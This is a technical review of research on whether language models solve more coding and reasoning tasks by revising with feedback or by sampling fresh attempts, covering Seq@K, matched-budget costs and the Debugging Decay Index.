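Models have more room to improve with feedback on harder tasks, such as those in CLBench DKR. This benchmark tests reasoning with specialist knowledge supplied in the prompt, and an answer has to meet every item on a rubric. Across 28 tasks and six models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.2 tied for first on pass@5 with 14.3%. With feedback, Opus 4.7 rose from 7.1% to lead with 50.0%, while DeepSeek came second with 42.9% and GPT-5.2 fifth with 28.6%. The new order may partly reflect who wrote the feedback, because Opus and GPT-5.2 wrote their own critiques, while GPT-5.2 wrote those for the other four models in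 a different style.

Yen and colleagues then looked for a general relationship across 26 pairs of a model and a benchmark. Pass@5 and Seq@5 had a rank correlation of 0.68, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the other. But both scores include the first attempt, which is the same under either method. To remove it, they compared only the gains from the later attempts:

gain from sampling = pass@5 − pass@1

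gain from feedback = Seq@5 − Seq@1

The correlation between models' gains from more independent tries and their gains from feedback was −0.08, so the first doesn't seem to predict the second.

That is the study's most direct answer, but it is a weak measurement. The confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.31, so there could be a moderate relationship in either direction. Extra samples produced no gain in 11 of the 26 pairs, and none of the pairs involved coding. The subtraction also puts models that start well at a disadvantage because they have less room to gain. On AdvancedIF, Sonnet went from 40% to 100% and Qwen3.6 Max from 67% to 100%, so Sonnet's gain is nearly twice as large even though both models repaired every failure.

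### How revisions fail

As the previous section described, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's coding revisions were copies of the program that had just failed. On the account-balance task, for example, Qwen was given the same failing call that led Sonnet to the right function name, but its second and third programs were identical to its first. Its fourth response pointed out the mismatch and called it a copy-paste error in the prompt, but kept the old name. Its fifth program was again identical to the first.

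Other revisions change the wrong part of the response. In one AdvancedIF task, the model plays an adviser on side jobs who must decline unrelated questions, and a user asks whether AI has made painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 failed the same requirement five times by answering the question instead of declining. The feedback pointed out the mistake, but each revision made the same argument and recommended a different side job, first live event painting, then pet portraits, then painting commissions.

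Revisions like this are common. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 842 revisions. It labeled 22% as satisfying none of the requests in the feedback and another 34% as satisfying only some. The revisions that satisfied none almost never passed. A second model labeled a sample of 165 revisions and agreed with the first on 80% of them, but agreement was lower on CLBench DKR, and no humans checked the labels.

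A CLBench DKR task with 18 requirements shows how a regression can cancel out a repair. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems. The number of failed requirements fell by one with each attempt, from four on the first to one on the fourth, which still did not flag a damaging generalization about a group. The fifth attempt fixed this, but it also rewrote material that it should have referred to someone else, a requirement the previous two attempts had met. The run therefore ended with one failed requirement, the same number as before the fifth attempt.

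Two models with the same Seq@5 can also succeed at different points in the run. Yen and colleagues describe the timing with two fractions:

early-gain share = (Seq@2 − Seq@1) / (Seq@5 − Seq@1)

last-gain share = (Seq@5 − Seq@4) / (Seq@5 − Seq@1)

The early-gain share is the fraction of the total improvement that comes from the first revision, and the last-gain share is the fraction from the final one. On CLBench DKR, Gemini 3 Flash had an early-gain share of 0.86 and a last-gain share of zero, so a user could stop it after two attempts and lose little. Opus 4.7 had shares of 0.33 and 0.07, so it was still improving slightly at the end. These fractions are based on very few tasks. Gemini gained only seven tasks in total, six of them on the first revision. The fractions also depend on the setup. Qwen3.6 Max had an early-gain share of 0.20 in one setup and 0.50 or more in two others with a different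 critic and grader.

### Skill or extra information?

Detailed feedback reveals part of what the verifier grades. These coding runs show the model two failed tests after each of four attempts, so it may see up to eight of the cases that decide its score, along with the correct answers. The prompt includes an instruction not to hard-code these cases, but there is no separate set of hidden tests to check whether the model followed it.

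The HumanEval Pro scores suggest that this information matters a lot. Sonnet failed nearly two thirds of these short problems in five independent tries, then solved almost all of them after seeing failed tests. Its programming skill is unlikely to have improved so suddenly, so many prompts probably left some detail unspecified, such as the exact form of the output, and the tests settled it. Yen and colleagues removed the tasks with missing function names, but they warn that other defects may remain.

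All four models got the same kind of feedback, but their scores ranged from 45.8% to 97.5%, so the information in the feedback cannot fully explain the results. The test details probably raise scores overall, while the differences between models show how well each one uses those details.

The bare notice of failure gives a cleaner comparison because it doesn't reveal which test failed or why. The model is told only, "Your previous solution failed the hidden tests. Please revise the code." Even without seeing the tests, Sonnet scored 17 points above its pass@5 on MBPP Pro and 26 points above it on HumanEval Pro. Gemini gained 8 to 10 points, while DeepSeek and Qwen changed by no more than about 3 points in either direction. Yen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's gain to its ability to work out for itself why the code failed. Seeing its earlier programs may also help a model try something different,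 whereas five independent samples may all misread the prompt in the same way.

On CLBench DKR, the bare notice was useless. Yen and colleagues took all the rubric items that a model's first answer failed and counted how many its best later answer met. The results, pooled over five models, were:

- 36.5% with independent retries and no feedback
- 34.4% with a bare notice of failure
- 36.8% with a critique from a model that had not seen the rubric
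- 73.8% with a critique from a model that had seen it

Retrying alone fixed more than a third of the failures, and a critique added nothing to that unless its writer knew the grading criteria. With critiques from a writer who did, each of the five models fixed 70 to 77% of its failures. In these results, the feedback made far more difference than the choice of model.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, found the same pattern on 1,000 problems from law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. When they asked models to improve their answers without guidance, most scores barely changed over five turns, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points. When they told models which checklist items an answer had failed, most large models scored above 90% by the fifth turn. Users who can state exactly what is wrong will get similar results, but a Seq@K score measured with an informed critic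 will be too optimistic for the many users who can't.

The amount of history in the prompt can also change the score. When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, scores barely changed on the two coding benchmarks but fell by 6 points on CLBench DKR and 14 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions.

### Whether other studies agree

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, tested 13 open-weight models on four sets of problems, including programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. One model attempted each problem, and another acted as a teacher and commented on its failures, for up to ten attempts. They used a measure that avoids penalizing models with a strong start:

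normalized gain = (success within K attempts − success on the first) / (1 − success on the first)

Normalized gain is the share of initially failed problems that the model went on to solve. Models with similar first-attempt scores often had very different normalized gains. On three of the four problem sets, including Codeforces, gpt-oss-120B solved more problems at first than Gemma4-31B, but Gemma usually gained much more and finished ahead. In Yen and colleagues' coding tests, by contrast, the early leader stayed ahead.

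Cupiał and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement came from feedback. On Codeforces, models gained 17.8 points when they kept their earlier attempts in view but received no comments. They gained 23.8 points with comments they wrote themselves and 35.1 with the best teacher available for each model. Models therefore achieved about half of the largest gain without any comments. That share may be an underestimate, because choosing the best teacher after seeing the results inflates the 35.1 beyond what a user could expect. Attributing the whole rise from Seq@1 to Seq@10 to feedback would therefore overstate its effect.

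*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier coding study, comes closer to how people use an assistant. It shortened the descriptions of programming problems to one sentence, so the ten models tested had to get the missing details from a simulated user. The study compared each model's rank in this setting with its rank when it received the full description and had one attempt. On LiveCodeBench problems, some models moved four places. On a scale from 0 (the same order) to 1 (a complete reversal), the two rankings differed by 0.22 to 0.35 when the user commented on specific lines of code. Most of the movement was among the weaker models, and those at the top generally stayed there.

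## When does revising a failed program beat starting again?

Revising a failed program tends to beat starting again when the feedback shows what is wrong and the model acts on it. Fresh attempts do better with small models and on some contest problems. Both approaches nearly always score higher than a single attempt. If fresh attempts do just as well as revision for the same money, there is little reason to replace pass@k.

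*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) shows why revision should be compared with fresh attempts, not only with the first attempt. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small coding model, solved 56.6% of 378 short Python problems on its first attempt. Allowing up to eight revisions guided by test output raised this by 12.2 points to 68.8%, while allowing up to eight fresh attempts from the original prompt raised it to 74.9%.

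### Matching the budget

In a matched-budget comparison, both methods may spend the same amount, counted in attempts, tokens or dollars. These counts can disagree because a revising model usually rereads its earlier work. If the original prompt has P tokens and each failed attempt adds A tokens of code and feedback, the total input for K attempts is:

fresh attempts: K × P

revising: K × P + A × K(K − 1)/2

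The last term grows roughly with the square of K because the input to the second attempt includes one earlier failure, the input to the third includes two, and so on. The table breaks down the earlier example of a 2,000-token prompt, in which each failure adds a 2,500-token program and 500 tokens of feedback.

| Attempt | Input tokens, fresh | Input tokens, revising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
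| 2 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 40,000 |

Providers also charge for output tokens, often at a higher rate than for input. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, each 2,500-token program costs as much as 12,500 input tokens. Five fresh attempts then cost as much as 72,500 input tokens, while five attempts with revision cost as much as 102,500, enough to pay for seven fresh attempts. The revising score should therefore be compared with pass@7, not pass@5. A revising run of 20 attempts costs as much as 59 fresh attempts.

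The fifth attempt uses 26,500 tokens as a revision and 14,500 as a fresh start, so the revision has to be about 1.8 times as likely to succeed to match the fresh start's chance of success per token.

The difference in cost is smaller in some setups. If the model sees only its latest failure, as in Refine@K, input grows in proportion to K, and five attempts cost about as much as six fresh ones. If the model writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning and code per attempt but only the code goes into the next prompt, revising costs 4% more than starting fresh each time. A revising run can also stop early when a program passes, which helped make Seq@3 cheaper than pass@5 in Yen and colleagues' tests.

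Getting feedback by running tests uses no model tokens, but *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) points out that asking a model to judge an answer can take as much compute as generating another one.

### The objection in 2023

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, when many researchers were comparing self-repair with a single attempt. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS. The model wrote several initial programs, then explained what was wrong with each one that failed and wrote a repaired version. Every program counted towards the budget, so they compared ten initial programs with one repair each to the same model's pass@20.

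With that split, GPT-4's success rate on APPS was 1.05 times its pass@20. When it wrote two initial programs and repaired each ten times, 22 programs in all, its success rate was 0.97 times its pass@22. Olausson and colleagues concluded that variety among the first programs mattered most, because it raised the chance that one was close enough to correct to be worth repairing. The pattern was broadly the same when they counted tokens instead of programs.

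The gains also depended on the model and the difficulty of the problem. GPT-3.5 gained little on APPS overall, but up to 34% over fresh sampling on the hardest problems. But each failed program got only one round of repair, so the study doesn't show what further rounds would do.

### Contest problems where revision fell short

More recent models don't always benefit from revision either. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 322 contest problems in which a program has to discover part of its input by querying a judge program. For example, it might have to find the third zero in a hidden array by asking for the sums of intervals it chooses, using a limited number of queries. The model writes the program but takes no part in this exchange.

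Li and colleagues calculated pass@5 by drawing ten fresh programs per problem and applying the counting formula. For Refine@5, they gave the model up to five rounds and, after each failure, showed it feedback from running its program.

| Model | Pass@5 (%) | Refine@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 51.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 26.2 | 22.7 |
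| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Refine@5 is lower in every row. DeepSeek with reasoning solved 36.0% of problems in the first round of its revising run, compared with an average of 33.2% for its fresh programs, so bad luck on the first attempt doesn't explain its result. The differences are small, though, with a gap of only nine problems for GPT-5.2, so it is safer to conclude that revision didn't help than that it did harm. Fresh sampling would probably have had a larger advantage if the two methods had been given equal tokens instead of equal attempts.

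The errors that remained help explain why revision gained so little. GPT-5.2 had 151 unsolved problems after the first round and 104 after the fifth. Compile errors fell from 6 to 1 and violations of the query rules from 21 to 4, but wrong answers fell only from 92 to 65, and runtime errors rose from 2 to 14. A query format error points to a specific line, while a wrong answer may mean the program needs a different strategy for choosing its queries.

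### Specifications where revision won

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a large advantage for revision on a different task in *AUXSPEC*. Their model writes specifications, which state precisely which inputs a program must handle and which outputs are correct. The specifications are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical statements. A specification counts as successful if it compiles, passes a set of test cases and is approved by several language-model judges.

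Wang and colleagues used 75 of the 118 problems in ICPC-Eval and allowed up to 16 calls to their 27-billion-parameter model on each. Independent samples solved 61.3% of the problems. When the model received compiler messages and the judges' objections, it solved 62.7% within four calls and 82.7% within 16. With compiler messages alone, it solved only 44.0%.

That last figure mostly reflects when the runs stopped, so it doesn't show that compiler messages are worse than no feedback. In the compiler-only condition, a run ended as soon as a specification compiled. All 75 runs reached that point, most within two calls. The judges then rejected 42 of the specifications, which the model had no chance to revise. These runs also used far fewer calls than the 16 independent samples, despite having the same nominal budget.

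The 82.7% depends on judges that both wrote the objections and decided what counted as a success, so the model could keep revising until no objections remained. Their approval was a good but imperfect sign of quality. In a separate check on the main benchmark, reviewers confirmed 90 of 100 accepted specifications. A general-purpose model might also gain less from revision, because Wang and colleagues had trained this one to repair its own failures. Repair tasks made up 40% of each batch in the final stage of training.

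Revision has also done better than starting again when both used the same number of tokens. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that, with 160,000 tokens per problem, successive refinement solved about 49% of contest programming problems and parallel generation solved about 45%. Parallel generation finished sooner, however, which may matter more to someone waiting for an answer.

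*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found that revising also beat sampling at a matched budget when agents were speeding up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on a graphics processor. This work suits revision because many small improvements can add up. But the benefit depended on the model's prior knowledge of the programming language. In CUDA, a common language for graphics processors, more kernels generally compiled and gave correct results in later rounds. In a compiler's internal language, where the models had less prior knowledge, feedback made their output less reliable.

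### What the feedback reveals

The wording of the feedback alone can make a large difference to how often repairs pass. Olausson and colleagues took 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong and collected two explanations of each fault from GPT-4 and two from human programmers. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each explanation. Using its own explanations, 33.3% of its repairs passed, compared with 52.6% using the programmers'. Of the 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the programmers' were plainly inaccurate.

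*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison using 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. Each of two models started with a set of eight programs per problem and could revise each program up to eight times. The starting programs were the same for every kind of feedback. In one condition, the models saw only their previous code. In another, they also saw the official judge's verdict and score.

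The other conditions used Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model that Deng and colleagues trained to review programs. Arbiter can run its own tests but has no access to the official tests or a correct solution. It gives a verdict on whether the program is correct. If it detects a possible fault, it also gives a written diagnosis and usually a short script that generates an input on which the program should fail.

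The table shows the results for the harder divisions, in points out of 100. Each figure is the average best score from up to eight submissions.

| Feedback | Qwen3.6-35B, Gold | Qwen3.6-35B, Platinum and Open | GPT-OSS-120B, Gold | GPT-OSS-120B, Platinum and Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | 52.4 | 9.5 | 62.8 | 12.8 |
| Previous code only | 59.8 | 16.6 | 81.6 | 28.5 |
| Official verdict and score | 64.7 | 17.4 | 86.0 | 35.5 |
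| Arbiter's verdict and script | 65.9 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 35.8 |
| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 69.0 | 20.1 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| All three from Arbiter | 67.7 | 19.3 | 88.6 | 38.3 |

Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis gave the best result in every column. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of the diagnoses and judged 83% correct. The diagnoses were also often specific enough to act on. Of the 163 correct diagnoses that identified a real bug, 82% pointed to particular code and 54% also said what the code should do instead.

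Adding the script to the diagnosis didn't help consistently, but failing tests may still be useful as feedback. The script generates only the input, not the correct output. It was also missing from about half of the reviews of Qwen's programs and nearly three quarters of the reviews of GPT-OSS's, partly because Arbiter had accepted many of the programs.

The table has no condition in which the models started again, and it compares methods at equal numbers of submissions, not equal compute. Arbiter wrote an average of 35,000 to 47,000 tokens per review on programs from this contest. Someone paying for tokens could use them to generate new programs instead, but a contestant with limited submissions might prefer the reviews.

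Deng and colleagues' test on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics comes closer to comparing revision with fresh sampling. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, GPT-OSS-120B's initial programs had an expected score of 240 out of 600. Revising them with Arbiter's feedback raised the expected score to 385, above the gold-medal threshold of 361. Revision less than doubled the number of programs the model wrote, but Arbiter's reviews took additional compute.

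Revising with the official judge's feedback gave an expected score of 335. It started with only ten programs per problem because each request for feedback used up a submission, while the Arbiter method started with 50 for each program it needed. The 50-point difference between the two methods therefore reflects the variety of starting programs as well as the quality of the feedback.

### When the first program gets in the way

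Showing a model its failed program may make it less likely to find a better approach. Verma tested this with four kinds of retry after the same failed first attempt. The model got the original prompt alone, the failed program with a notice that it was wrong, the program with its test output, or the program with its test output and a request to explain the fault first.

Showing the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models their failed program with the notice lowered their final scores by 6.1 and 6.9 points compared with starting again. Replacing the notice with test output made no significant difference. When the models were shown their failed program, 33 to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14% of fresh attempts. Asking for an explanation reduced this copying, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model then used 5.5 times as many output tokens as it did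 when starting again, and scored lower.

The harm was smaller in models with better first attempts. Across six configurations from two model families, seeing the failed program and the notice lowered scores by amounts ranging from 13.8 points for the weakest model to 1.9 for the strongest. Six configurations are too few to establish a general rule, but the trend is plausible because a better model's failed program is more likely to be worth fixing. It also fits Yen and colleagues' finding that Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, did far better with only a notice of failure than with fresh attempts.

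Stronger agents can still keep bad code. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), agents took over software projects that contained another agent's flawed work. In failed runs, they kept 86 to 99% of the lines they inherited, and 59 to 88% of these runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. One agent identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failures, while three others each did so in at most two of 30.

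Exact feedback doesn't always stop a model from repeating an earlier draft. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) gave models precise feedback on writing tasks, such as producing a text of an exact length. In 79 to 90% of the failed runs, the model repeated a complete earlier draft.

The evidence that clearing the conversation helps is mixed. In a second configuration of *Escalate on Failure*, two runs that started a new conversation before the slower attempts solved 222 and 219 exercises, while three runs that kept the existing one solved 215 to 217. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) gave agents 20 attempts with a fresh context and 20 without, each limited to 60 model calls. The fresh context changed how the agents failed but didn't raise their success rate.

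For real software bugs, the best available comparison leaves it unclear whether a model should see its earlier failure. Ye and colleagues repeated their experiment with a larger model, which left 85 failures to retry. Compared with a plain retry, showing the model the transcript of its failure raised the success rate by 10.6 points, and showing it a written lesson raised it by 7.1. The margins of error were about ±19 points, larger than either gain.

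### Splitting a budget between the two

A developer can combine revising with starting again. Olausson and colleagues got their best results from many initial programs with one repair each. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* also reports its best results from a mixture, with 16 rounds of checking and refinement in each of up to 16 parallel runs.

The best mix of revising and starting again depends on the budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how quickly coding agents improved as they used more tokens. In long sessions, the harness periodically condenses the conversation to make room for more work. After the first few condensations, the agents improved no faster than they would have with independent attempts, so a larger budget was better used on more parallel sessions than on one very long one.

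### What a fair comparison holds constant

Many of the disagreements above come from differences in the experiments. A fair test of revision against fresh attempts needs to control several things:

- **Total cost.** The budget should include reread prompts, reasoning and any tokens spent on writing feedback. Reporting scores at several budgets also shows whether the winner changes.
- **The first attempt.** Both methods should start from the same set of failures, so that neither benefits from an easier set of remaining tasks.
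- **Checking and stopping.** Both methods need the same checks for deciding when to stop and which program to keep. A separate set of hidden tests should decide the final score.
- **Sampling settings.** Fresh attempts need some randomness. Verma found that with randomness turned off, the model returned an identical program every time, which would have made starting again useless.

It also helps to include a condition in which the model sees its failed program and is told only that it was wrong. Without this condition, a poor result could mean either that the feedback didn't help or that seeing the old program hurt.

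Verma's experiment comes closest to this design. All the methods shared the same first attempts and used the same sampling settings for retries. They had equal limits on attempts but not on tokens, and the feedback quoted tests that also counted towards the score. Both flaws should have favored revision, but fresh attempts still did better for the two smaller models.

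## How quickly do models converge, and when does more feedback stop helping?

In most published tests, models make nearly all their successful repairs within the first three or four revisions. The Debugging Decay Index, a measure from 2025, treats the decline after that as a loss of debugging ability. A simpler explanation may be that the model has already solved the easy tasks and only hard ones are left. The cause matters to anyone running an agent, because starting again can help a model that is stuck on a bad idea but won't make a hard task easier.

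### Measures of speed

A Seq@5 score gives the same credit for a task solved on the fifth attempt as for one solved on the first. Three other measures take speed into account:

- The mean turn to solve is the average number of the attempt that first succeeded, counting only solved tasks.
- Median iterations to solve (MIS), which Zhang and Kothari introduced in 2026, covers every task. A task solved on attempt t scores t, an unsolved task scores one more than the limit, and MIS is the median of these scores.
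- Mean reciprocal rank, borrowed from the evaluation of search engines, gives 1/t to a task solved on attempt t and zero to an unsolved task, then averages over all tasks.

The table applies all three to invented results for three models, each with up to five attempts at the same five tasks.

| Model | Attempt that solved each task | Solved | Mean turn | MIS | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
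| A | 1, 1, 2, 5, unsolved | 80% | 2.25 | 2 | 0.54 |
| B | 1, 1, unsolved, unsolved, unsolved | 40% | 1.00 | 6 | 0.40 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, unsolved | 80% | 2.00 | 2 | 0.40 |

For model A, the mean turn is (1 + 1 + 2 + 5)/4 = 2.25. The median of 1, 1, 2, 5 and 6 is 2, and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/5 + 0)/5 = 0.54.

Model B has the best mean turn because it solved tasks on the first turn or not at all. If Model A had failed its fourth task, its mean would have improved from 2.25 to 1.33. The same bias appears in ICPC-Eval, where DeepSeek V3 has a better mean (1.0) than o3-mini High (1.21), although DeepSeek V3 solved 5 problems and o3-mini High solved 34. Mean turns are safe to compare only over tasks that both models solved.

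Mean reciprocal rank includes the failures but heavily favors first attempts, so B and C tie at 0.40 even though C solved twice as many tasks. MIS doesn't distinguish between models that solve fewer than half the tasks. They all score one more than the limit, so a model that solved nothing would score the same 6 as B.

Zhang and Kothari gave four models 450 LeetCode problems and picked out the 32 that the models failed most often. They then gave the models up to ten attempts at each of these, with feedback. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept solving more problems as the attempts went on, while DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often stopped improving after one or two attempts.

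The MIS figures come from preliminary runs of DeepSeek-R1 with different sampling settings. Six of the settings each solved 62.5% of the problems, but their MIS ranged from 4 to 9. MIS is unstable at that success rate because the median problem is about four fifths of the way down the list of solved problems, ordered from fastest to slowest, so a few late successes can change it substantially.

Two cases show the difference between converging and stalling. On one problem, o4-mini's program checked too few candidate answers. The model added more after each failing test, and the share of tests passed rose from 98.3% to 99.1% and then to 100%. On another, DeepSeek-R1's program was too slow. It passed 99.56% of the tests on nine of its ten attempts and 99.85% on the other, but never finished all the tests within the time limit.

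### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn proposed the index to measure how quickly revisions lose their effect. They start from a success rate for each attempt:

I_i = S_i / N_i

Here S_i is the number of problems solved on attempt i, and N_i is the number still unsolved just before it. This is the conditional success rate from earlier sections, pooled over all problems. They then fit an exponential curve to these rates:

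E(t) = E_0 · e^(−λt)

E_0 is the share of problems solved on the first attempt, t is the number of revisions so far, and λ is the decay rate. The half-life, the number of revisions after which the rate has halved, is ln 2/λ. More generally, the rate has lost θ% of its starting value after

t_θ = ln(100/(100 − θ)) / λ

revisions, rounded up. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, has a λ of 0.462, so its half-life is 0.693/0.462 = 1.5 revisions. It loses 80% after 1.609/0.462 = 3.5 revisions, which rounds up to 4. Adnan and Kuhn suggest t_θ as the point at which to stop revising or start again.

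The index includes E_0, λ, t_θ and R², which measures how closely the curve fits the data and equals 1 for a perfect fit. Adnan and Kuhn call an R² of at least 0.9 excellent, 0.7 to 0.9 good, and anything lower poor. They tested 18 models on HumanEval, allowing six attempts per problem. Six of the results follow.

| Model | Solved on first attempt (%) | λ | t_50 | t_80 | Fit | Solved within six (%) |
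|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.9 | none | none | none | Too few points | 100.0 |
| GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 90.2 | 0.762 | 1 | 3 | Poor | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 76.2 | 0.462 | 2 | 4 | Excellent | 94.2 |
| Codestral 22B | 58.5 | 0.339 | 3 | 5 | Good | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 1.114 | 1 | 2 | Excellent | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7 | 0.119 | 6 | 14 | Poor | 11.0 |

Thirteen of the 18 fits were excellent, one was good and three were poor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model, solved everything so quickly that it left nothing to fit. Llama 2 has the lowest λ, which is meant to indicate persistence, but its initial success was so low that it had little room to fall. Adnan and Kuhn therefore read λ together with E_0, and advise relying mainly on E_0 when the fit is poor.

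*Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models*, published in *Scientific Reports* in December 2025, claims that most models lose 60 to 80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. But it measures the loss from the first attempt, when the model hasn't debugged anything. Much of the drop therefore comes from comparing how often a model writes a correct program for an average problem with how often it repairs one for a problem it has already failed.

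### The restart experiment

Adnan and Kuhn also tested restarting at t_50 or t_80, where they cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. With a restart at t_50, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, a gain of 16 problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 gained 7.9 points and Mistral Instruct gained 8.5.

The text and the table are inconsistent in places. The text describes six models, all of which improved with the earlier restart, but the table lists nine, and two of those, Codestral and Devstral, each solved one fewer problem. Some decay rates also differ. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B has a λ of 0.330 in one and 0.474 in the other, which changes its t_80 from 5 to 4.

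A more serious problem is that Adnan and Kuhn did not compare their restarts with six independent samples. A restart replaces a revision with a fresh attempt, and Verma found that small models did better with fresh attempts throughout. If restarting after every failure, which is pass@6, scored as well as restarting at t_50, then neither the decay curve nor the timing based on it would explain the gain. Adnan and Kuhn also used the same 164 problems to fit the curves and test the restarts.

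### How the rate can fall when nothing decays

Suppose a model makes independent attempts at 10,000 tasks, of which 5,000 are easy and 5,000 are hard. Every attempt has the same 0.9 chance of solving an easy task and the same 0.1 chance of solving a hard one. The table shows the expected results.

| Attempt | Easy tasks left | Hard tasks left | Solved on this attempt | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
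| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 500 | 4,500 | 900 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 50 | 4,050 | 450 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 5 | 3,645 | 369 | 0.10 |

The pooled rate drops by nearly two thirds after one attempt because nine tenths of the remaining tasks are hard, even though the model is as good at every task as before. With independent attempts, the pooled rate can never rise, and it falls whenever the remaining tasks differ in difficulty.

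The index's calculation doesn't correct for this. It comes from PyCapsule, a system for writing and debugging Python that Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025) described in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*. They write that dividing by the number of unsolved problems isolates each attempt's contribution from cumulative progress, but the division adjusts only for how many problems remain, not for which problems they are.

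A close fit to the exponential curve doesn't rule out this explanation either. Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of solving three quarters of the tasks and no chance of solving the rest. Six independent attempts would have pooled success rates of about 0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.02, 0.004 and 0.001. Fitting the decay formula to these rates gives a λ of about 0.85 and an R² of about 0.99. Under the index, this would count as an excellent fit and a reason to restart after one or two revisions. Restarting would change nothing, because the attempts were already independent.

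PyCapsule's results are consistent with a changing mix of tasks. Its success rate fell sharply even though it shows the model only the original problem and its latest program. That program could still mislead the model, but a growing conversation can't have caused the drop. Adnan and colleagues suggest that stronger models fix more errors early, "leaving fewer tractable problems for later iterations".

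### What fresh attempts reveal about the decline

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven newer models up to four revisions of each HumanEval program. Their pooled success rate was 80% on the first attempt and 34%, 14%, 12% and 4% on the successive revisions. For four of the models, Arimbur also drew five independent samples per problem. The best check on the decline is to see whether these fresh attempts show it too.

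| Model | First attempt (%) | Within five attempts, revising (%) | Pass@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 93.3 | 90.9 |

Earlier failures can't affect independent samples, but the samples' final solve rates were within four points of the revisions'. Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.1% of problems on its first attempt and reached a pass@5 of only 79.9%, so each later fresh attempt must have solved about 12% of the remaining problems, compared with about 8% for each revision. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures are about 15% for fresh attempts and 21% for revisions.

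Most of the decline therefore appears even without debugging. These averages are approximate because the first-attempt rates come from the revising runs, which used no randomness, while the independent samples used some. The problems are also short and fairly easy. But Ye and colleagues' experiment on real bugs supports the same conclusion, since plain retries of failed tasks succeeded about half as often as first attempts.

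Difficulty also seems to depend partly on the task itself. *DARE* (2026) defines a task's difficulty as the share of agents that fail it, and compares separate groups of agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Largely the same tasks were harder for each group.

Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, reach the opposite conclusion. They gave five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to five passes at buggy Python programs that each model had failed to fix in one pass. Most of the successful repairs came in the first two passes. After that, the models kept making similar edits in the same places. Jaiswal and colleagues write that the unsolved problems "are not harder" and that the models' own reasoning got in the way. But they didn't try fresh attempts on those problems, and the models may well have repeated themselves because they couldn't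 solve them.

### How many revisions are worth allowing

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini in several existing tools that write, test or translate code, allowing up to ten repairs. The first three or four repairs produced most of the gains, and results improved little after the fifth to seventh.

Their measure is the percentage increase in the number of completed tasks from one repair to the next. This increase shrinks even if all tasks are equally hard and the model never gets worse. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success, the share of tasks completed goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, so the increases are 50% and then 17%. Their results are useful for seeing where extra repairs stop helping much, but they can't show why the gains shrink.

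The shape of the curve also depends on when the model gets the information it needs. Kiecker and colleagues ran one tool, OpenCodeInterpreter, with and without tests in the first prompt. The first repair increased the number of completed tasks by 4.6% when the prompt included the tests and by 871% when it didn't, because the model then didn't get the tests until that repair. Later repairs had similar effects in both versions.

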